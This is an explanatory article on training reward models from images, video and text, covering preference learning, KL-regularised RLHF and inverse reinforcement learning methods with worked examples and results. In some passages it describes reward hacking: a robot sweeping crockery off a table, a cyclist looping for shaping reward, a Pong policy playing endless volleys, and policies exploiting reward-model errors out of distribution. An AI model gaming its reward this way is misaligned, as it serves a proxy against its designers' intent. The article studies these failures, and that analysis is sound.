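# Learning reward functions from images and text with deep neural networks

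## What a reward model is and why one is learned from raw inputs

A reward model is a neural network that takes in raw input, such as camera frames or text, and returns a single number for how good that input is. Engineers use this number to train a second system, such as a robot controller or a chat model, adjusting it until its behaviour earns higher scores. The method suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers and then train the chat model to earn high scores from it. The practice continues in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a language model into an assistant, where a publicly available reward model with eight billion parameters supplies every reward in one stage.

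### Policy, reward and utility

A robot tidying a table receives an observation at each moment, such as a camera image and its joint angles, and carries out an action, such as closing its gripper. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Each action brings a reward, which is a number. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that change the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward. Many of these methods discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1.

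For some tasks, the reward takes one line to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. No reward that short works for a robot cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) uses this task and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward function, since the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors. If an engineer gives the robot one point for each object that leaves the table, it may well learn to sweep the crockery onto the floor.

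The utility function, an older idea from economics and decision theory, ranks outcomes by how much someone wants them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the average of such a function. The preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, and stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third one. Also, for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two must be equally desirable. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses this theorem to work out how reward and utility are related. Suppose the utility of a session of tidying is the number of objects in their proper place. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility it causes, such as +1 for shelving a cup or −1 for knocking one off the shelf. These rewards add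 up to the change in utility over the whole session, because the intermediate terms cancel.

However, a reward of this kind depends in general on everything that has happened so far, which the robot and its supervisor may be unable to remember. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward depending only on the latest step requires a fifth condition on preferences. Without discounting, the condition is that, in a coin toss between two histories, it must not matter which one starts with a given extra step. Ordinary goals can break one condition or another. For example, "Tidy as fast as possible, but break no more than one plate a week on average" includes a constraint, and goals with constraints can violate the condition about mixing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single reward number cannot encode goals that a person finds incomparable, meaning that the person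 neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equal.

Chat models avoid most of the difficulty with time steps. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, an episode is one prompt and one answer, and the reward applies to the whole answer. Because there is only one step, reward and utility are the same, and a reward model is a learned approximation of a utility function over answers. It is still a fixed function, though, while the preferences of the people it learned from change over time.

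### Rewards from hand-chosen features

Before 2015, researchers who wanted to learn a reward mostly assumed that it was a weighted sum of features, meaning quantities that an engineer had picked in advance. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w their weights. They tried this on a simulated highway with 15 features. Five recorded the car's lane, counting the strips off the road on either side as lanes, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car ahead or behind in the same lane. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in a given style, and the algorithm looked for weights under which that driving beat every policy it had found so far. For a considerate driver the weights came out at −0.077 for a collision, −0.044 for leaving the road on the left, +0.032 for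 the right lane and about +0.008 for each of the other two. For a driver trying to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234.

A reward like this is easy to read, and two minutes of driving were enough to fit it. Learning the reward also spared engineers from adjusting it by hand until the behaviour looked right, which Abbeel and Ng knew to be the usual practice in industry and from work on their own robots. But somebody still had to choose the 15 features, and Abbeel and Ng left open the problem of how to construct features automatically.

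A simulator can report features such as lane and distance directly, but a camera image consists of several hundred thousand brightness values, none of which is good or bad in itself. A reward computed as a weighted sum of pixels rewards brightness at fixed positions in the image, regardless of which object is there. Moving a cup a few centimetres can therefore change the score even when the move doesn't matter to the task.

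A weighted sum of features can fail to express the right reward even when the features are sensible. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that carries a cup and should keep it away from a laptop. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the cup is full and another equals 1 when it is above the laptop. Only the combination is bad, so the reward should be −1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. No pair of weights achieves this. A full cup elsewhere is harmless, so the weight on "full" must be 0. An empty cup over the laptop is also harmless, so the weight on "above the laptop" must be 0 too. With both weights at 0, a full cup over the laptop also gets a reward of 0. The engineer can add "full and above the laptop" as a third feature, but would then need similar features for the phone and the stack of library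 books. Bobu and colleagues argue that for most real tasks, nobody can list all the necessary features in advance.

For text, the counterpart of hand-made features was a formula such as BLEU for translation or ROUGE for summaries. Both measure how many words and phrases the output shares with a version written by a person. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used learned rewards with a view to tasks where such formulas are poor proxies for the real goal. For example, a summary that wrongly inserts "not" into its key sentence can still score well, because it shares nearly every word with the correct summary.

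### A network in two parts

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. They pointed out that the weighted sum is itself a simple network, with its inputs connected directly to a single linear output. With layers in between, a network can represent combinations like the full cup over the laptop. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of a grid, remove the need for hand-made spatial features.

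Reward models since then have mostly kept the same anatomy. A stack of layers turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), the representation. A final layer, the score head, reads that list and returns one number:

r(x) = w · h(x) + b.

This is Abbeel and Ng's formula with a learned representation, h(x), in place of the hand-written features φ(s). The score head is much smaller than the network that produces h(x). Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its representation is 1,280 numbers long, so the score head needed only about 1,280 weights. They set these weights at random, then trained the model on human choices. In the arrangement Lambert gives as the default, the head uses the representation at the last token (a word or piece of a word), by which point the network has processed the entire prompt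 and answer.

Bobu and colleagues note that a flexible network learning from raw inputs can fit one demonstration of the cup and laptop with many different rewards, such as one for keeping the cup upright or one for following curved paths. Ruling out the wrong rewards takes a lot of varied data, which a good set of hand-made features would make unnecessary. The same ambiguity arises without neural networks. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had already characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal.

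### From comparisons to scores

The obvious way to train such a network would be to ask people for scores and fit them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. Comparisons are easier, so the usual training data are preference pairs: two clips or two answers, with a label for the one that a judge preferred. To get from pairs to scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

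P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1 more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to chess Elo ratings, where the difference in points predicts how likely each player is to win. On the usual Elo scale, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

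Training minimises, over all the labelled pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer 1 point below. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. That strength is 0.27 when the order is correct and 0.73 when it is wrong, so most of the adjustment comes from pairs that the network gets wrong. The adjustment passes back through the score head into the layers below, and this is how comparisons shape the representation.

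The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result. With text, the two answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt makes no difference. A score of 3 on one question and 5 on another therefore need not mean that the second answer is better. To standardize their rewards, Ziegler and colleagues rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on answers from the original language model.

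Multiplying the rewards does change the predicted probabilities, so the Bradley–Terry scale has a definite unit. Differences on this scale measure how reliably judges choose one answer over another, not how much they care about the choice. Nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typo, so the gap in reward is large. If judges split evenly over which of two pieces of medical advice is safer, the gap is close to zero, even when the stakes are high.

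The model also imposes consistency. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it must predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real judgements may not fit this pattern, and Lambert lists failures of transitivity among the ways measured preferences depart from the theory. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the model's best fit gives all three the same score.

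### Training a policy against the scores

Once the reward model exists, the simplest plan is to train the policy to maximize the expected score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that, for a language model, the best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward model is perfect. In practice, this makes the text repetitive and less fluent.

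Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the policy as it was before this stage of training. The objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability to answers that are rare under π₀. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat.

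This objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the short proof. Write q for the distribution on the right-hand side and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log q(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Put this into the objective and the terms in π₀ cancel, leaving β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ q). No choice of policy affects the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals q. Korbak and colleagues read the result as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

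Two answers are enough to see it work. Let the reference policy give each a probability of 50%, let their rewards be 1 and 0, and let β be 0.5. The weights are then exp(2), about 7.39, and exp(0), which is 1, so the new policy gives the better answer 88% of the time and the worse one 12%. Comparing this with two other policies shows why it wins:

| Share of the better answer | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 |
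|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the reference policy. At β = 1, the new policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it almost never gives the worse one. The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy had given the better answer only 1% of the time, then at β = 0.5 the new policy would still give it only about 7% of the time.

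Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, so Bradley–Terry is not necessary and an ordinary classifier could be used instead. Order is enough for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It is not enough under the KL penalty, because in the formula the size of each gap between rewards determines how far the policy moves. Doubling every reward preserves the order but has the same effect as halving β.

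Errors in the reward pass through the same exponential. If the reward model scores an answer 1 too high, then at β = 0.5 the odds of that answer against a correctly scored one are about 7.4 times too high.

### Out of distribution

An input is out of distribution for a reward model when it is unlike the model's training data. The model's scores for such inputs are extrapolations, with no nearby labels to constrain them. Whether an ordinary classifier encounters such inputs is a matter of chance. The problem is worse for a reward model because training the policy changes the inputs that the reward model has to score.

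If the reference policy produces a peculiar style of answer once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 5,000 preference pairs drawn from that policy contains about one example of it, so the reward model's score for that style is close to a guess. If that score is 5 points above everything else, then at β = 0.5 the solution multiplies the odds of the style by exp(10), about 22,000, and the trained policy uses it 69% of the time. If the guess was wrong, the reward model is now wrong about most of the answers the policy produces.

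*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a form of covariate shift, a change in the inputs between training and use. It defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two sources of the change. Prompt shift occurs when developers train the policy on different questions from those the labellers saw, and policy shift occurs when the policy's answers to the same questions change. The KL penalty acts only on policy shift. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

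A shift in prompts can disrupt training by itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trains a family of reasoning models, found that prompts from outside the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. It returned to prompts from the preference data and excluded mathematics prompts, which had lowered scores on a competition test by 2% in early runs. Good results on stored data also don't guarantee good scoring later. *Rufus-Air* compared several preference datasets and found that the reward model separated chosen from rejected answers most widely on HelpSteer3. But once the policy was writing the answers, the same model had difficulty scoring them consistently because HelpSteer3's instructions were broad and complex.

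How far the scores go wrong has to be measured, and sometimes they remain reliable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward based on a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. It compared the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that a small policy produced in training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy had not found a kind of answer that the reward overrated on average. That run was short, and its questions could be marked with an answer key. Researchers have mostly seen overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls, during longer optimisation against rewards for helpfulness or style, where no key exists.

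## Reward networks trained on demonstrations, from 2015

The first reward networks learned from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a competent controller doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward that would explain such behaviour. Recovering a reward is useful because it can be reused in new settings more easily than copied behaviour. For example, a reward for getting plates into the rack can train a new policy in a different kitchen, where movements copied from the first kitchen may not work. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

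### Many rewards, one behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact condition for a reward to fit. Suppose the environment has finitely many states, R lists the reward of each, and the matrix P holds the probabilities with which the demonstrated actions lead from one state to the next. The long-run value of every state is then V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, the solution of V = R + γPV. The demonstrated behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action with its own matrix Pₐ,

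(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every state. In words, the demonstrated action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to.

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any set of demonstrations, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by adding their own preferences among rewards. According to The Gradient, they looked for the reward that put the largest gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, while penalizing the total size of the rewards, which leaves most states at zero. Both are sensible ways to break ties, but the engineer chooses them without support from the demonstrations.

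Throwing out the zero reward still leaves a large family of rivals. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of N steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a long episode with discounting, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the second depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Engineers had used extra rewards like these, known as shaping, to speed up learning, but the results were sometimes odd. A simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that did not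 have the potential form. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding a potential difference is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

For inverse reinforcement learning, this means that demonstrations can't separate a reward from its shaped versions. The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose a robot is at a fork between two doors. The left door leads to the goal room and the right door to a storeroom, and the robot stays in whichever room it enters. The true reward is 1 per step in the goal room and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the goal room is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the fork 9 and the storeroom 0. Shaping the true reward with these values as potentials gives a reward for actions. Going left earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, going right earns 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9, and staying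 in either room earns 0. This reward still sends the robot left. But if the rooms are swapped, left still earns 0 and right still earns −9, so the robot goes into the storeroom.

### A reward map trained on visit counts

Wulfmeier and colleagues built their 2015 method on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2008. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses a path with probability proportional to exp(total reward along the path). If one path earns 3 and another earns 2, the demonstrator takes the first about 2.7 times as often. Mistakes are therefore possible, but those that lose more reward are rarer. The assumption also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would make all paths equally likely, but it still allows shaping. Without discounting, adding a potential difference to the reward changes the total by the same constant for every path between a given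 start and finish, so the probabilities don't change.

Training works on a grid map and repeats four steps:

1. The network reads the features of every cell and outputs a reward for each, which gives a reward map.
2. A planning algorithm solves for the policy that the current reward map implies.
3. The program follows this policy forward from the start and computes how often it expects to visit each cell.
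4. It subtracts these expected visits from the demonstrated ones and sends the difference back through the network.

The fourth step works because the difference in visits equals the slope of the log-probability of the demonstrations with respect to each cell's reward. If demonstrators cross a bridge on nine journeys out of ten and the current policy crosses it on four, the bridge's difference is +0.5 and training pushes its reward up. Training pushes down the reward of cells that the policy visits more often than the demonstrators do. When the visits match in every cell, the differences are zero and training stops changing the rewards.

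The benchmarks were small synthetic worlds, with demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid containing coloured objects, a cell is good if it lies within 3 cells of one colour and within 2 cells of another, bad if it is only near the first, and neutral otherwise. A weighted sum of features failed to capture this rule. The network matched the best earlier method, which used Gaussian processes (a way of interpolating smoothly between known examples), but it needed more demonstrations to do so. It also overfitted slightly more when Wulfmeier and colleagues added irrelevant colours.

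Binaryworld was harder. Every cell is red or blue, and its reward is positive if exactly four cells in the surrounding 3-by-3 block are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so a single cell's colour is a poor guide to the reward. The block has 512 possible colour patterns, and the Gaussian process method gave inaccurate rewards for those absent from its training data. The network reconstructed the reward map accurately from 128 demonstrations, apparently because it had learned something close to counting blue cells.

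In both of these tests the network received ready-made features, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour. Wulfmeier and colleagues then removed these features and supplied only what stood on each cell, so convolutional layers had to learn the spatial relations. With more demonstrations, the results approached those obtained with the ready-made features. They could not have exceeded them, because the true reward was defined in terms of those features. The "raw input" was a grid of symbols, much simpler than a camera image. The second step, solving for the policy, also requires a complete model of the environment's dynamics, which describe how actions change the state.

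### Learning on a robot with unknown dynamics

Nobody has such a model for a robot pouring almonds. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact solution with samples from the robot itself. They worked with a cost c, which is just a reward with its sign reversed, and minimised

average c over the demonstrations + log Z.

Minimizing the first term lowers the cost of what the demonstrator did. Z is the sum of exp(−c) over every possible trajectory. Because of it, the network can't reduce the loss by lowering all costs equally. Lowering them all by 1 reduces the first term by 1 but raises log Z by 1, so the loss stays the same. Computing Z exactly would require covering every motion the arm could make, so Finn and colleagues estimated it from trajectories the robot had tried, dividing each one's exp(−c) by the probability of having tried it.

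Such an estimate is poor if the samples miss the low-cost trajectories, which dominate Z, so the method improves the policy and the cost together. In each round, the robot runs its current policy a few times and adds the new trajectories to the pool. The method then updates the cost network on the whole pool and moves the policy a step towards lower cost. The policy step fits simple linear models of the dynamics around the latest trajectories, so it doesn't need a physics model in advance. To curb overfitting, Finn and colleagues also penalised costs that fluctuated sharply over time and costs that did not fall steadily along a demonstration.

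They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. For placing a plate in a dish rack, their handwritten cost function had produced a motion aggressive enough to crack a plate. The policy trained with the learned cost succeeded every time, while an earlier sampling method never did. For pouring almonds into a cup, the new method succeeded 84.7% of the time and the earlier one 10%. A cost function without hidden layers scored 0% on pouring, which is good evidence that the task needed a neural network.

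The learned cost worked less well on its own. When Finn and colleagues froze the finished pouring cost and used it to train new policies for the cup positions, success fell to 34%. The cost explained the demonstrations only near the trajectories the robot had sampled. The researchers suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost on hard tasks, which is practical but gives up the main reason for learning a reward. The method was also limited in its use of vision. The cup's position came from features that a separate network had learned from unlabeled camera images, and an attempt to learn the cost directly from pixels failed because too many different costs fitted the data.

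### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went after the transfer problem directly. Their method, AIRL, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator looks at single steps and estimates the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator, while the policy tries to make its own steps indistinguishable. The discriminator has a fixed form,

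D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the policy's known probability of taking action a in state s and f is the part to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). It therefore seeks high f while keeping its actions varied.

If f is unrestricted, this method imitates well but learns a bad reward. Training settles when the discriminator can do no better than D = ½ everywhere. At that point exp(f) equals π(a|s), so f is the log-probability that the demonstrator would take that action. Like the reward for the robot at the fork, it favours "left" whatever lies behind the door.

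Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g takes only the current state as input, and h can learn whatever shaping fits the data. At the fork, g can be 1 in the goal room and 0 elsewhere, while h takes the values 10, 9 and 0. Together they reproduce the 0 for left and −9 for right. The engineer then discards h and trains new policies on g, which is still 1 in the goal room after the swap.

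The guarantee that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, requires that the true reward depend only on the state, the dynamics be deterministic, the demonstrations come from an optimal policy in the maximum-entropy sense, and training reach its optimum. The environment must also be what Fu and colleagues call decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step, and a chain of these links must connect every state to every other. A piece that has to alternate between black and white squares breaks this condition, since no square leads to both colours. Allowing the piece to stand still would satisfy the condition. Fu and colleagues also proved that a reward can stay correct under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone.

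In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward. A version that also used actions learned a shaped reward, which produced a policy only slightly better than random when the dynamics changed. In a small maze with a wall moved between training and testing, only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With a policy trained on the AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. A policy copied from the intact ant by GAIL, which imitates without recovering a reward, scored −58.8 and did not move the ant forward. The learned reward was therefore good enough to produce a new gait, but training on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as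 much.

Hiding actions from the reward can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. An engineer therefore has to guess whether the environment will change. Collecting more varied demonstrations is another option. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirmed that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour in one environment leaves the reward undetermined. They then showed that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

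### New objects, and fewer demonstrations

AIRL's theorem covers new dynamics over familiar states, but not objects absent from the reward's training data. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush for an art class and learns "pack the paintbrush" instead of "pack art supplies". The paintbrush is a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the goal in training but isn't the reason for it.

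GIFT keeps the learned reward fixed and changes its input. A language model first compares the demonstrations with ordinary trajectories in the same scenes and describes the intent behind them, such as keeping liquids away from electronics that water would damage. At test time, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judges whether each new object is relevant to that intent. If it is, GIFT substitutes a training object with the same role, so the reward scores modelling clay, for example, as though it were a paintbrush. Otherwise, GIFT treats the object as a distractor.

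Amin and colleagues compared GIFT with matching new objects to old ones by image similarity, by description similarity, and with a language model that was not given the intent. They used four simulated tabletop tasks and more than 50 objects, and kept each task's test objects out of its training. They measured how often the reward was higher for the preferred trajectory in a pair. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks, placing a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching by appearance or name wrongly included broomsticks and toothbrushes and left out the clay, and for the intent "store valuables" it rated a paper ring close to a diamond one.

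The gain is real, but the reward model contributed little to it. In these experiments, the reward model was a weighted sum of features much like those of 2004. All the generalisation comes from information about clay and paintbrushes encoded in the language model. The experiments also gave the system a symbolic description of every object, which a robot with only a camera would have to produce correctly by itself.

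Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use camera images and only five demonstrations. Their system, FLORA, locates the gripper and the relevant objects in the first frame, tracks points on them in three dimensions, and expresses the motion in coordinates centred on the objects. This removes most of the information about colour, texture and camera angle. A language model then writes a short program that scores progress from the motion. A numerical search tunes the program's thresholds and weights, and the language model revises the code based on the results.

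FLORA uses the progress number as a potential, adding its change from step to step to a success signal of 0 or 1. The same kind of shaping made rewards ambiguous for AIRL, but here it speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. That guarantee covers only the added term, so any error in the success signal remains in the reward. Because the shaping terms cancel, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment also earns about the same total as one that never touched it. FLORA therefore adds milestone bonuses that the robot keeps after a later failure, and it records the milestones as part of the state so that the guarantee still holds.

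Xu and colleagues compared FLORA with reward models, including LIV and ReWiND, that were trained on large collections of video and language. On eight simulated tasks, each model ranked ten successful, ten partly successful and ten random attempts. The scores below are correlations between each model's ranking and the ranking from the simulator's own reward, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test condition | FLORA | ReWiND | LIV, fine-tuned |
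|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Object and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Camera turned 30° | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Object colour and size changed | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

FLORA scores highest in every row. Xu and colleagues describe its rewards as invariant, but that is too strong a word for these figures. Changing the objects lowers FLORA's score by 0.27 and ReWiND's by only 0.08, though ReWiND's was lower to begin with. The results on a real arm are more impressive. The robot used FLORA's box-opening reward unchanged and practiced for 30 minutes on each variant. It opened two unfamiliar boxes in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts, and succeeded in 15 of 20 after the camera had moved by nearly 45 degrees. With ReWiND's reward, it succeeded in 0, 0 and 2 attempts.

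Five demonstrations are enough only if they are varied. On a lever-pulling task, the ranking score for moved objects fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only one eighth of the usual range of positions. FLORA also assumes that progress never needs to reverse. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it partway out, and the shaping term penalises it for doing so. In theory the penalty doesn't change which policy is best, but a robot with an hour to practise may never find that policy.

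In one ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced the written program with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and trained it on the same tracked motion with the same objective. On new successful attempts, the transformer's score had a correlation of 0.99 with time, compared with 0.97 for the program. But it was worse at ranking good and bad attempts, scoring 0.60 to the program's 0.80. All five demonstrations ended in success, so the network had learned to measure progress through a successful attempt but had no failed attempts to learn from.

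## Reward networks trained on comparisons of video clips, from 2017

Only someone who can do a task can demonstrate it. Few people could steer a one-legged simulated robot through a backflip, but most can see which of two attempts came closer. Christiano and colleagues therefore based their 2017 method on such comparisons. A policy may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person can watch, so they trained a reward model to predict people's judgements and used it to supply the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's experience.

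### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy plays a game or moves a robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
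3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then trains on its updated predictions.

The reward model scores single moments, but each label covers a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards within each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(sum of r over clip A − sum of r over clip B).

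People choose the clip they prefer without marking which moments made it better, so the network has to learn this from what the preferred clips have in common. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, so one careless answer can't produce a very large loss.

For Atari games, the input was the last four frames of the screen, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 brightness values. Four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units turned these into one number. The researchers blacked out the score display so that the network could not get the reward from it. For the simulated robots, they used a smaller network that received the simulator's measurements instead of images.

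To choose pairs of clips, the researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models on different resamplings of the comparisons. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the models disagreed most. The policy trained on the average of the three rewards. Choosing pairs by disagreement was crude and, on some tasks, did worse than choosing at random. Better methods now exist, but it is less clear that they improve the policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared several ways of learning from chosen and random pairs. The reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well over 12 control tasks.

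### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the policy and used to measure how well it performed. Some labels came from contractors. Others were synthetic, produced by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually comes before success. On the four-legged "ant", human labels led to better performance than synthetic ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved useful guidance.

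The seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, gave more mixed results. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or approach training on the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the method improved the policy but never matched training on the true reward. With human labels, the policy for Qbert never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the true reward gives an untrained policy little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

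Christiano and colleagues then taught robots behaviours for which no reward function existed, and did the labelling themselves. The one-legged robot learned to do backflips in a row from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. The only evidence of success is video, but a backflip is easy to recognise. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

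Asking people about clips instead of single frames made a large difference on the robot tasks, because a frame shows where a robot is but not what it is doing. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. People also needed a while to understand any scene, however short, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time, rather than the time needed to get oriented, determined how long a comparison took.

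### Why the labels have to keep coming

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, while the policy was still poor, and the results were much worse. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

This happens because a policy visits different states as it improves. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so early clips probably contain many examples of losing and few of winning. A reward model fitted only to those clips captures only part of the true reward. If people keep labeling new clips, the comparisons change along with the policy. Once the policy can keep a rally going, people can compare rallies that win a point with rallies that don't, and they choose the ones that do.

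In the full method, the program collected 500 Atari labels before training and then collected more at a decreasing rate. The rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to one eleventh by the end of training, at 50 million. On this schedule, about a quarter of the labels collected during training come from the second half.

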